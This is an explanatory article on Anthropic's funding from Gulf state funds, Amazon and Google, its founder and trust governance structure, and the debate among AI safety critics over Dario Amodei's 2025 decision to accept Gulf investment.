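# Anthropic's investment from Gulf states, Amazon and Google, and how AI safety critics judged it

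## Anthropic, its investors and its critics

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe. To pay for computing power, it has raised money from venture capital firms, large technology companies (above all Amazon and Google) and investment funds owned by Gulf monarchies. When its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, Amazon and Google together owned about 28% of the company.

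The technology companies and the Gulf funds are both awkward backers for Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell AI models that compete with Claude, and they rent Anthropic the machines Claude runs on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff in July 2025 that taking Gulf money would enrich "dictators". Some critics share Anthropic's worries about AI, which raises the question of whether they judged OpenAI, which also took Gulf money, by the same standard.

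### The founding argument and its price

The founders quit OpenAI in 2020. A Reuters story, which Ya Libnan ran as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), connects the group's separate course with its own vision for AI safety. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the reasoning more fully. It starts from scaling laws, the finding by several of the founders in 2019 that a model improves predictably as its makers enlarge it and train it on more data. The computation behind the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, so the founders thought that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. They also held that nobody knew how to train such systems to behave reliably, and that competition could push companies or states to deploy them anyway.

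The argument led to a company rather than a university laboratory or a campaign for regulation because Anthropic added one further premise, that safety research has to happen on "frontier" models, the largest and most capable of their time. Anthropic argued that the worst problems may appear only in systems near human ability, and that some safety methods do not work on small models at all. Its examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge. It also said that researchers need to watch how well a method works as models grow. Finally, it expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on large models would produce convincing evidence of the danger.

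Anthropic conceded that research motivated by safety can hasten the arrival of dangerous systems, but said that a laboratory that holds back too far ends up studying obsolete ones. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, also from 2023, the company wrote that effective safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them. It added that it had to be a viable business to foster a "race to the top", meaning competition that raises safety standards.

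If the premise about frontier models holds, someone careful ought to be at the frontier, but the argument doesn't establish whose money they may take. It also sets no limit on how much they may raise, because the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising as long as the frontier advances.

Anthropic's listing documents showed third-quarter 2026 revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and compute commitments of $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A compute commitment is a contract to pay for a minimum amount of computing power whether or not the buyer uses it. These commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, although the figures Anthropic gave investors show that revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year.

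This does not mean that Anthropic was running out of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the registration document for the listing in October, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The capital mostly backs commitments to buy computing power in future years, and Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to need more than it had yet ordered.

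### The funding record

Private companies usually raise money in lettered rounds, each of which sets a share price that implies a valuation for the whole company. According to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list of the main backers, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in 2021, and the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million Series C in May 2023. Series E raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The table lists the larger deals.

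| Date | Deal | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Amazon and Google investments | Amazon $8 billion; Google up to $2 billion | — | Amazon, Google |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia commitments | Microsoft up to $5 billion; Nvidia up to $10 billion | — | Microsoft, Nvidia |
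| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue, ICONIQ |
| April 2026 | Amazon and Google commitments | Amazon $5 billion, then up to $20 billion more; Google $10 billion, then up to $30 billion more | — | Amazon, Google |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia; also MGX |
| November 2026 | Nasdaq listing at $83 a share | $93.5 billion public offering; $26.0 billion private sale | $1.5 trillion | Public investors; Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four chip companies |

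Adding up the rows gives too high a total, because amounts marked "up to" are maximums and Series H included $15 billion that the big cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic (2026) reported that $91.6 billion of the public offering went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. The $1.5 trillion valuation comes from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

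The first row has no valuation because much of that money came as convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. They let a young company raise money before its value is settled, and they pay the lender very well if the share price then rises. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts the conversion price of Amazon's notes at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, compared with $83 at the listing.

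The size of the stake other investors got for their money also depended on when they invested. A billion dollars bought a little over half a percent of Anthropic at the Series F valuation and about a tenth of a percent at the Series H valuation. Because the Gulf funds invested late, they could spend heavily and still own only a small part of the company.

### Who controls the company

Ownership of Anthropic is largely separate from influence over it. The company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the public purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal status gives directors latitude more than it constrains them.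 Anthropic said in 2023 that it does not make directors accountable to anyone other than stockholders.

Most of the control therefore rests on two special shares, neither of which carries a claim on profits. The founders' share, Class F, belongs to a company that the seven founders own, and it has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business. A majority of the seven decides how to cast them. Holders of Class A, the stock that the public can buy, split the remaining 49.9%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, and that the share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and they keep their votes when they do.

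The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes, which its leaders had never had before, to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

The other special share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. At the time of the listing, they chose four of seven, according to Ya Libnan. Class F and Class A holders together elect the other three, but in practice the founders choose them. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of those seats.

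Until the listing, holders of voting preferred stock, which investors in private rounds usually buy, had their own director. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the discussion forum LessWrong, identified that director as Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. The new structure reserves no seat for these investors.

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. A Class N share generally converts to Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, who then gets Class A voting rights.

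People outside the company have long doubted that the trust's position is secure. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that allow a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The post also relays an assurance that Amazon and Google own no voting shares and so would not count towards such a supermajority. In October 2026 loops found no override in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. Later that month the registration document appeared, and Mowshowitz read it to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would make them a greater threat to it than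 the company's largest investors.

The trust's first five trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation. AI Lab Watch considered them the trust's AI safety experts, and both soon left. By October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thought this group was a respectable governance body but was not built around AI safety.

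None of these rules limits influence that does not depend on votes. A company that depends on a supplier for its machines has reason to keep that supplier satisfied. An investor can also have soft power, meaning influence without formal rights, because the company hopes it will invest in the next round.

### The Gulf funds

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, usually built from oil and gas income or trade surpluses. Gulf sovereign capital is money from funds controlled by the governments or ruling families of Gulf monarchies. Sovereign wealth funds commonly invest in large technology deals, including funds from outside the Gulf such as Singapore's GIC, which helped lead Series G.

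Of these funds, MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) matter most for Anthropic. MGX is Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment firm. G42, an AI conglomerate, and Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, founded it in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that MGX seeks more than a financial return. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that MGX owned stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and that it was already an Anthropic shareholder before Series H. QIA, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, had invested in Anthropic and xAI. Semafor also noted that Anthropic had at first ruled out money from the region on national security and moral grounds, then backtracked.

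### The safety critics

Safety critics are a loose group of researchers, writers and campaigners who judge AI companies mainly by the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter, AI Lab Watch tracks what the companies do about safety, and much of the argument takes place on LessWrong and the related Effective Altruism Forum, often under pseudonyms. Many of these critics agree with much of what Anthropic says about the danger but dispute its response.

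The critics' oldest worry about funding is that it speeds up AI development. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the forum version of the 2023 essay, granted that large models are expensive, that the money has to come from somewhere and that deals with companies like Google or Microsoft may seem necessary. But the commenter saw OpenAI and Anthropic pushing AI forward by racing each other, and found this frightening. It is hard to see how Anthropic could dismiss this worry out of hand, since investment pays for computing power and, by the company's own scaling argument, more computing power makes models more capable.

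Outside influence is a different concern, and it depends much more on who the investor is. Even without voting rights, a fund or a cloud company could press for early access to a model, a data center on its own territory, or silence on some subject.

Critics also fear that money will make Anthropic less likely to keep its promises. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that if AI safety proved close to unsolvable, it might have to work to halt AI progress for the time being. That would be painful with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments outstanding. Mowshowitz thought this financial pressure already showed in the registration document. In his reading, Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and declined to slow down unless the whole industry did. He also took its core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, meaning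 AI that builds better AI, which Anthropic presented as necessary to keep up with its rivals.

That is one reader's judgment, and most companies try to sound ordinary in this kind of document. Other passages in the same filing suggest otherwise. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, and said it had passed up commercially attractive products, such as image and video generators, to keep computing power for research and safety, as Ya Libnan reports.

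How much any of this counts against a particular investor depends on one's view of Anthropic. Critics who reject the company's founding argument have reason to object to all of its investment, whether from Amazon or Qatar. Anyone who accepts the argument needs Anthropic to be well funded, and can object only to money that comes with conditions or from investors who ought not to profit.

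## Anthropic's case for taking Gulf money

On July 20, 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." WIRED obtained the message and published extracts, which are still the fullest known account of why Anthropic, which warns about authoritarian AI, decided it could take money from authoritarian governments.

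### Where Anthropic stood in 2024

In March 2024, shares amounting to about 8% of Anthropic came up for sale. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had bought them for $500 million before it went bankrupt. The Block relayed a CNBC report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. One source said Anthropic's executives cited national security. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* put the stake's value at more than $1 billion and reported that the founders could reject buyers but took no part in running the sale.

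Anthropic gave up no capital by turning the Saudis away, because the proceeds were going to FTX's customers. In 2025, the money on offer would have gone to Anthropic itself.

The refusal also did not cover all Gulf money. A UAE investment firm later bought part of the FTX stake, a purchase that *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) contrasts with the Saudi refusal. The sources don't explain why national security ruled out Saudi Arabia but not the UAE. China may be part of the reason. *Oil money meets AI* (Nover) reported at the time that the Emirati company G42 had recently cut its Chinese ties. Alexa Parks of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nover that no Saudi firm had yet had to choose between Chinese and Western technology, and that Riyadh would be content to pursue both until it had to.

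FTX's shares in Anthropic carried little formal power. Amodei told Big Technology (2025) that he had seen enough red flags in FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to keep him off the board and give him non-voting stock. If that restriction passed to the next owner, a Saudi buyer would have received a claim on Anthropic's profits but no say in running it. Anthropic still objected to a Saudi buyer. A year later, Amodei argued that a roughly similar stake was acceptable, which looks like a change of mind rather than an old rule applied to a new case.

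Amodei made his best-known statement on authoritarianism between the two decisions, in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate" and that democracies therefore had to be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, because authoritarian states might otherwise overpower them and might use AI to abuse people at home. The passage contrasts awkwardly with the memo, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* put the two side by side, as did several other outlets.

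The memo is consistent with the essay only if "set the terms" is about control. On that reading, an autocracy may own a small share of an AI company so long as it has no influence over what the company builds or whom it serves. The memo contradicts the essay on a broader reading, in which democracies should also avoid making autocracies richer from AI because wealth is a form of power too.

### What the money was for

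Amodei estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and wrote that without access to this money it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Under Anthropic's founding argument, a company that falls behind the frontier can no longer do the safety research that justifies its existence, so a lack of funding would also threaten its mission.

By Amodei's estimate, the pool of Gulf money was larger than Anthropic's entire valuation that summer, which Big Technology put at $61 billion. Big Technology also put the company's total fundraising at nearly $20 billion and its annualized revenue at nearly $4.5 billion. Anthropic could have hoped for only part of the Gulf money.

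Amodei sounded much less in need of money in public. In a podcast interview released ten days after the memo, he considered whether a company with $20 billion could compete with one that had $100 billion and answered "basically yes, because of the talent density" (The Singju Post, 2025). He said he had long told investors that if Anthropic could do for $100 million what others did for $1 billion, it would use their capital ten times as efficiently, and that its shortage of money was a temporary defect. He also said the data centers Anthropic was building with Amazon and others would be roughly comparable in size to its competitors'.

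Taken literally, a tenfold advantage would let Anthropic achieve with $20 billion what would otherwise take $200 billion, so it could have done without Gulf money. Before he sought Gulf investment, Amodei had also said that the funding gap had narrowed from about a thousandfold to about fivefold in three years.

The two statements can be partly reconciled. Amodei was promoting the company in the interview and defending an unpopular decision in the memo, so each statement probably leans toward its purpose. An efficient company also gets more out of each additional dollar, which makes extra capital more attractive even when the company could survive without it. But the interview makes it hard to read the memo as a claim that Anthropic needed the money. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would gain "a very large benefit" from the capital, which has to be weighed against the drawbacks of taking it in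 a way that a necessity would not.

The relevant amount is also smaller than $100 billion, because it is only the extra money Anthropic could raise, on terms it would accept, by including Gulf investors. The published extracts don't include an estimate of that amount.

### Why chips are different from shares

Amodei's main defense was that accepting an autocracy's money is different from building AI infrastructure in that country. Tangermann's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that Amodei drew this distinction about the Gulf and called it "dangerous" to hand key AI hardware to "authoritarian governments". He was referring to the AI supply chain, above all advanced chips and the large data centers that house them.

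In January 2026, Amodei set out the reasoning behind this more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described chips and chip-making tools as the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and argued that refusing to sell them to China's government was perhaps the most important single measure available. He then listed the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, in order: China's Communist Party, democracies with strong AI industries, non-democratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies.

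Most countries in this third group cannot train a frontier model, but Amodei worried that one of their governments could seize a data center on its territory and run the models inside it for its own ends. At a large enough scale, this would give the government something like a huge workforce of highly capable AI systems, which it could use for surveillance, propaganda or military planning. Amodei considered this danger smaller than the one from China, because having a data center doesn't by itself enable a government to build better models.

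Shares are different in this respect. A fund that owns half a percent of Anthropic can collect a return and sell its stake, but it cannot seize any part of Claude. If the danger from autocracies comes from their physical control of computing power, paying them a return does not change that danger.

Amodei's distinction between investment returns and hardware is weaker if a government can easily spend its returns on the chips he wants to keep from it. Export controls are supposed to prevent this, and Anthropic supports strict ones as part of a policy of limiting how far authoritarian regimes can develop and deploy advanced AI. In the Gulf, however, the controls were loosening just before Amodei wrote. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) reports that Donald Trump rescinded the Biden administration's framework for controlling AI chip exports on the day he arrived in Riyadh in May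 2025. Kurko adds that Humain, an AI company the Saudi government owns, announced a purchase of 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The Gulf states already had plenty of cash, so Anthropic's returns might have made little difference to what they could buy. That helps Amodei's case, but it is a separate argument from his distinction between returns and hardware.

Amodei applied the same distinction to customers. Tangermann quotes him as calling commercial service to the region a "pure positive", provided that Anthropic built no data centers there and enforced its usage policy, which bars using Claude for censorship and disinformation. The company's position in July 2025 was therefore that it would take investment from Gulf states and sell to them, but keep its data centers elsewhere.

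### Keeping the investment purely financial

The distinction between money and hardware is useful only if investors don't demand hardware in return for their money. To avoid such demands, Amodei sought investment that was "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", meaning a stake that pays its holder a return but gives no leverage over the company.

Anthropic could fairly easily exclude formal leverage by writing a contract that gave investors no board seat, voting rights, early access to models or promise to build locally. Amodei admitted that informal leverage was harder to exclude. He wrote that investors' "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give them some soft power and make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future".

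An investor can influence Anthropic without making a threat. Suppose a fund puts $2 billion into one round and Anthropic expects to need several times as much a year later. Anthropic's executives know that the fund might invest again and roughly what it would like, perhaps a data center or a friendlier tone on chip exports. They have a reason to avoid disappointing the fund before it has asked for anything, and an outsider couldn't detect this by reading the contract.

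An investor's soft power depends on how hard the investor is to replace. A fund that supplies 2% of a round, with others waiting to take its place, has very little, while one that could supply a third of the next round has a good deal. The more Anthropic needs Gulf capital to stay at the frontier, the more soft power the Gulf funds have. This makes it difficult for Amodei to argue with full force in the memo both that the money matters greatly and that it brings little influence.

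He seems to have noticed the problem, since according to Kurko he told staff he feared that the biggest sums might come only if Anthropic ended up "agreeing to some of these other things". In other words, only part of the $100 billion was on offer as purely financial investment, and nobody at Anthropic could know how much until they asked.

Amodei's rule was to take whatever the investors would give without conditions, and to "hold firm if they ask" for any. The rule fixes the terms and lets the amount vary. This is the right approach for a company that wants to protect its terms, since a fundraising target would put pressure on them whenever the money fell short. Staff can also check later whether Anthropic followed the rule, because granting any condition to a Gulf fund would break it.

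But the rule covers explicit requests, and soft power mostly works without them. A company can refuse every request and still gradually change its positions, because it has learned which ones would make the next funding round difficult. Amodei acknowledged a risk that the company's standards would erode, but the published extracts describe no safeguard against it beyond the resolve of the people in charge.

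### Acting after a ban has failed

A reader of "Machines of Loving Grace" might ask why Anthropic didn't refuse the money and urge other companies to do the same. Amodei replied that a company can consistently favor a rule against a practice for everyone, then engage in it once the rule has failed. He described a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gained an advantage by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". Nobody had prevented it, he said, and "we're now stuck with it as an individual company".

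This is a familiar collective action problem, which a small example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose there are two AI companies, Anthropic and a rival, and each can accept or refuse Gulf money. If only one accepts, it gains a competitive advantage worth 3 and the other loses 3. If both make the same choice, neither gains on the other. Each acceptance also does harm worth 1 to both companies, because both would prefer autocracies to have less wealth and influence. Each cell lists Anthropic's result first.

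| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic refuses** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **Anthropic accepts** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

Anthropic does better by accepting the money whether its rival refuses (2 against 0) or accepts (−2 against −4). The rival faces the same choice, so both accept and end up at −2, though both would have had 0 if they had both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A binding ban would help both companies, so each has reason to support one. Each also has reason to take the money if there is no ban, and a company that does both is not being hypocritical.

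The logic is sound as far as it goes, but it needs several things to be true.

In this example, accepting is the better choice whenever the advantage (*a*) is greater than the harm that the company's own acceptance adds (*c*), whatever the rival does. If the harm were 4 instead of 1, Anthropic would do better to refuse even after its rival had accepted (−7 for refusing, −8 for accepting). So the failure of a ban is never enough on its own to justify joining in, because it also matters how bad the practice is.

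Amodei has reasoned this way himself in another case, but reached the opposite conclusion. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons. Amodei wrote that in some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model. He noted that not every competitor had such classifiers and that nothing required companies to keep them, and he feared a prisoner's dilemma in which companies removed them to save money. Anthropic kept its own because the cost was tolerable and the potential harm was mass death, so he did not treat the lack of a common rule as permission to remove them. To defend the Gulf decision on the same basis, he has to hold that the harm from a purely financial investment is small compared with the advantage. That defense depends on the distinction between shares and chips, and on how well Anthropic can resist soft power.

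The case for accepting also depends on Anthropic's refusal being unlikely to change what others do. The rival's choice is fixed in the table, but a public refusal might shame a competitor or encourage lawmakers. Suppose the rival will certainly accept if Anthropic does, but will refuse with probability *p* if Anthropic refuses. Anthropic's expected result is then −4 × (1 − *p*) if it refuses and −2 if it accepts, so with these numbers it should refuse if *p* is above one half.

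In July 2025 it was probably far below that. In January, OpenAI had announced its $500 billion Stargate data center project with backing from an Emirati state-owned fund. In May, Trump had toured the Gulf with Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Kurko points out that nobody from Anthropic was there. It seems very unlikely that these ties would have unwound because Anthropic, one of the smaller companies, abstained.

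The limits that had failed, though, were mainly on chips. The framework Trump rescinded governed hardware exports, and the deals he promoted were largely about hardware and data centers. Those events are good evidence that restraint on Gulf infrastructure had collapsed, but weaker evidence about investment. The published extracts contain no sign of a proposed investment ban that Anthropic had supported without success. Tangermann reads Amodei as blaming the United States for failing to stop the race, but the words he quotes don't identify who failed or what they should have done.

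Some of the harm would also have happened without Anthropic. A Gulf fund that could not buy Anthropic's stock would have invested elsewhere, perhaps in OpenAI or xAI, and earned a return there. Taking the money therefore adds less to a dictator's wealth than it first appears to, perhaps much less. This argument does not apply to soft power, because a fund that invested only in OpenAI could not influence Anthropic with the prospect of money in a future round.

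Finally, the table shows only the companies' payoffs. These explain why Anthropic would take the money, but they justify the decision to an outsider only if Anthropic's position at the frontier also benefits other people. Someone who thinks Anthropic is just another company in a dangerous race has no reason to care about its competitive advantage, and would see the prisoner's dilemma as an accurate description of how companies rationalize their decisions.

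I would add one limit that the example makes easy to miss.

The collective action argument also sets no limit on what Anthropic may do. If rivals build data centers in the Gulf, the same reasoning would justify Anthropic building them there too. Amodei told staff that Anthropic had to make up some of its disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable". If that means less objectionable than its rivals, the standard changes whenever their conduct does. The one fixed limit was Anthropic's refusal to put data centers in the region, which rests on Amodei's view that they are too dangerous and not on the collective action argument.

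### Whether bad people may profit

Amodei conceded that Gulf investment would enrich "dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote. But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

He is right about that principle. Every large company has customers it hasn't vetted and suppliers whose owners it has never met. A company that took the principle literally could not have gone public either. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and some of the strangers who can now buy its stock are presumably bad people.

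Few people would propose a rule that strict, however. A company could instead refuse investment from the state funds of autocracies in private rounds, where it knows who is buying and can say no. Anthropic had applied a similar rule to Saudi Arabia in 2024 without visible difficulty. The broad principle's failure shows that Anthropic had to draw a line somewhere, but the case for drawing it at data centers has to come from the rest of the memo.

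Amodei also expected accusations of hypocrisy, which he filed under "Comms Headache". Tangermann quotes him describing the media as "always looking for hypocrisy" and as "very stupid", with a poor understanding of the substance. Some accusers overlook his distinction between money and hardware. A better complaint is substantive and draws on his own statements. He wrote in 2024 that democracies must set the terms for powerful AI, yet he acknowledged in the same message as the "Comms Headache" remarks that Gulf funds might gain some soft power over a leading AI company. If they did, an autocracy would have a small part in setting those terms.

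### The line on data centers since the memo

Gulf funds soon invested in Anthropic. MGX and QIA both joined its $65 billion funding round in May 2026, according to Semafor and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. That same month, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a policy paper that called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments like China's. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) objected that the paper left out Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept.

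Amodei returned to the subject of data centers in a footnote to his January 2026 essay. He granted that there were "some arguments" for building large ones in countries with varying forms of government, particularly if companies from democracies controlled them, because they could help democracies compete with China. He thought such sites posed little risk unless they were very large. On balance, he advised caution about building very large ones in countries with weaker rule of law and institutional safeguards.

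The footnote is softer than the memo, which made the absence of data centers a condition for doing any business in the region. It leaves more room for a change in company policy but should not be read as one, because it discusses what anyone should do, while the memo set out what Anthropic would do.

The commercial pressure has since grown. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published in September 2026 by the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington research group, cited a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their own area. It reported that Silicon Valley was exploring ways to move some of its computing abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were positioning themselves to host it. Anthropic has huge compute commitments, so it has an obvious interest in where the industry can build. Amodei's defense of the investment depends mostly on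 the distinction between taking Gulf money and building large data centers there, which Anthropic would lose if it ever agreed to build them.

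## The case against taking Gulf money

Critics of the Gulf investment accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, of doing harm, or of both. The hypocrisy charge is that Anthropic doesn't follow principles it professes. Any harm from the investment would be just as bad if Anthropic had never professed those principles, and a company can fail to follow its principles without doing much harm.

The usual defenses of the investment, most of them from Amodei's July 2025 memo, work differently against the two charges.

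| Defense | Against hypocrisy | Against harm |
|---|---|---|
| A share gives no access to chips or models | Works if Anthropic's principle is about who controls AI | Works for AI-powered repression, but not for enriching rulers |
| No ban exists and rivals take the money | Works, since a company can favor a rule and act otherwise without one | Works only if refusing would change nothing |
| The fund would earn its return elsewhere | Irrelevant | Works for most of the enrichment, but not for soft power |
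| The stake is small | Irrelevant | Reduces both the enrichment and the influence |

Hypocrisy can matter even when it does no direct damage. Anthropic justifies developing frontier AI partly on the grounds that it is more careful than its rivals, and outsiders have reason to doubt this when its conduct doesn't match its words.

### Consistency

Anthropic wrote in *2028*, its May 2026 paper on competition with China, that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Two weeks later, it sold more shares to Abu Dhabi's MGX in its Series H funding round.

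The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese laboratories have almost caught up and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI may free them from that need. Its main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance.

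The Intercept argued in its June 2026 article that Abu Dhabi fits much of this description. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 18 out of 100, with 5 out of 40 for political rights and 13 out of 60 for civil liberties. Political parties are illegal, and seven hereditary rulers hold all final authority.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42. He has run national security for the UAE since 2016 and has been deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*. The Intercept cites news reports and academic research linking him to campaigns to hack the phones of Emirati dissidents and human rights advocates.

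One of the surveillance cases involves ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government used for spying, according to a December 2019 report in The New York Times. The newspaper's sources were US officials familiar with a classified assessment. They said the app could track its users' conversations, movements and relationships, according to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019). Apple and Google removed it from their stores. The UAE banned most other internet calling services, including WhatsApp's, so residents had few alternatives. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who examined ToTok, found that it worked as advertised and had no malware or back door. If the allegation is true, the government needed only the app's normal functions to spy on users.

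The Intercept connects the chat app ToTok to MGX through Tahnoon and G42. Bill Marczak of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab tied the app to Tahnoon and G42 in a 2020 investigation. A former G42 engineer later told WIRED that AI analyzed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for activity the government considered suspicious. If the engineer is right, an Emirati company was already doing a version of what Anthropic warns about.

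Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake made Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments look like "a cynical policy position" rather than a sincere passion for democracy.

Anthropic's paper suggests a partial reply. The company wrote that it focused on the Chinese Communist Party because it is the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. China is also the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories trying to build frontier AI. The UAE may be about as repressive, but it is much less capable. The paper's proposals all concern access to technology, such as smuggled chips and the copying of American models, not who may own shares in an American AI company. Even The Intercept thought the UAE's stake was probably small and its influence limited.

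The US government also treats the UAE as a partner against China. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026) notes that the country joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI and supply chain security, in January 2026. In July, the Commerce Department issued a rule under which Emirati AI companies may no longer need individual licenses to buy American AI chips. If Anthropic takes Emirati money but keeps its own data centers out of the UAE, it is more cautious than the US government.

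This reply defends the policy better than the wording. If the important distinction is between China and countries aligned with Washington, Anthropic could have said so. Instead, it contrasted democracies with authoritarian regimes and added that it worried about "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". Anthropic had named MGX among its investors in February, but a reader of the paper could reasonably expect to learn about it there too. One sentence disclosing the investment would have answered much of the complaint.

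Tokson's inference about motives is harder to accept. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described this as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to the country. A purely cynical company would have had little reason to turn away paying customers, though the rule had some commercial value because Anthropic also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using Claude to build competing models. Whether the policy is right doesn't depend on motives, however, and Tokson himself generally agrees with restricting chip exports to China.

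The September rule also raises the question of whether Anthropic applies a test to customers that it doesn't apply to investors. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Claude is not available, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic said that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the people who work there would prefer.

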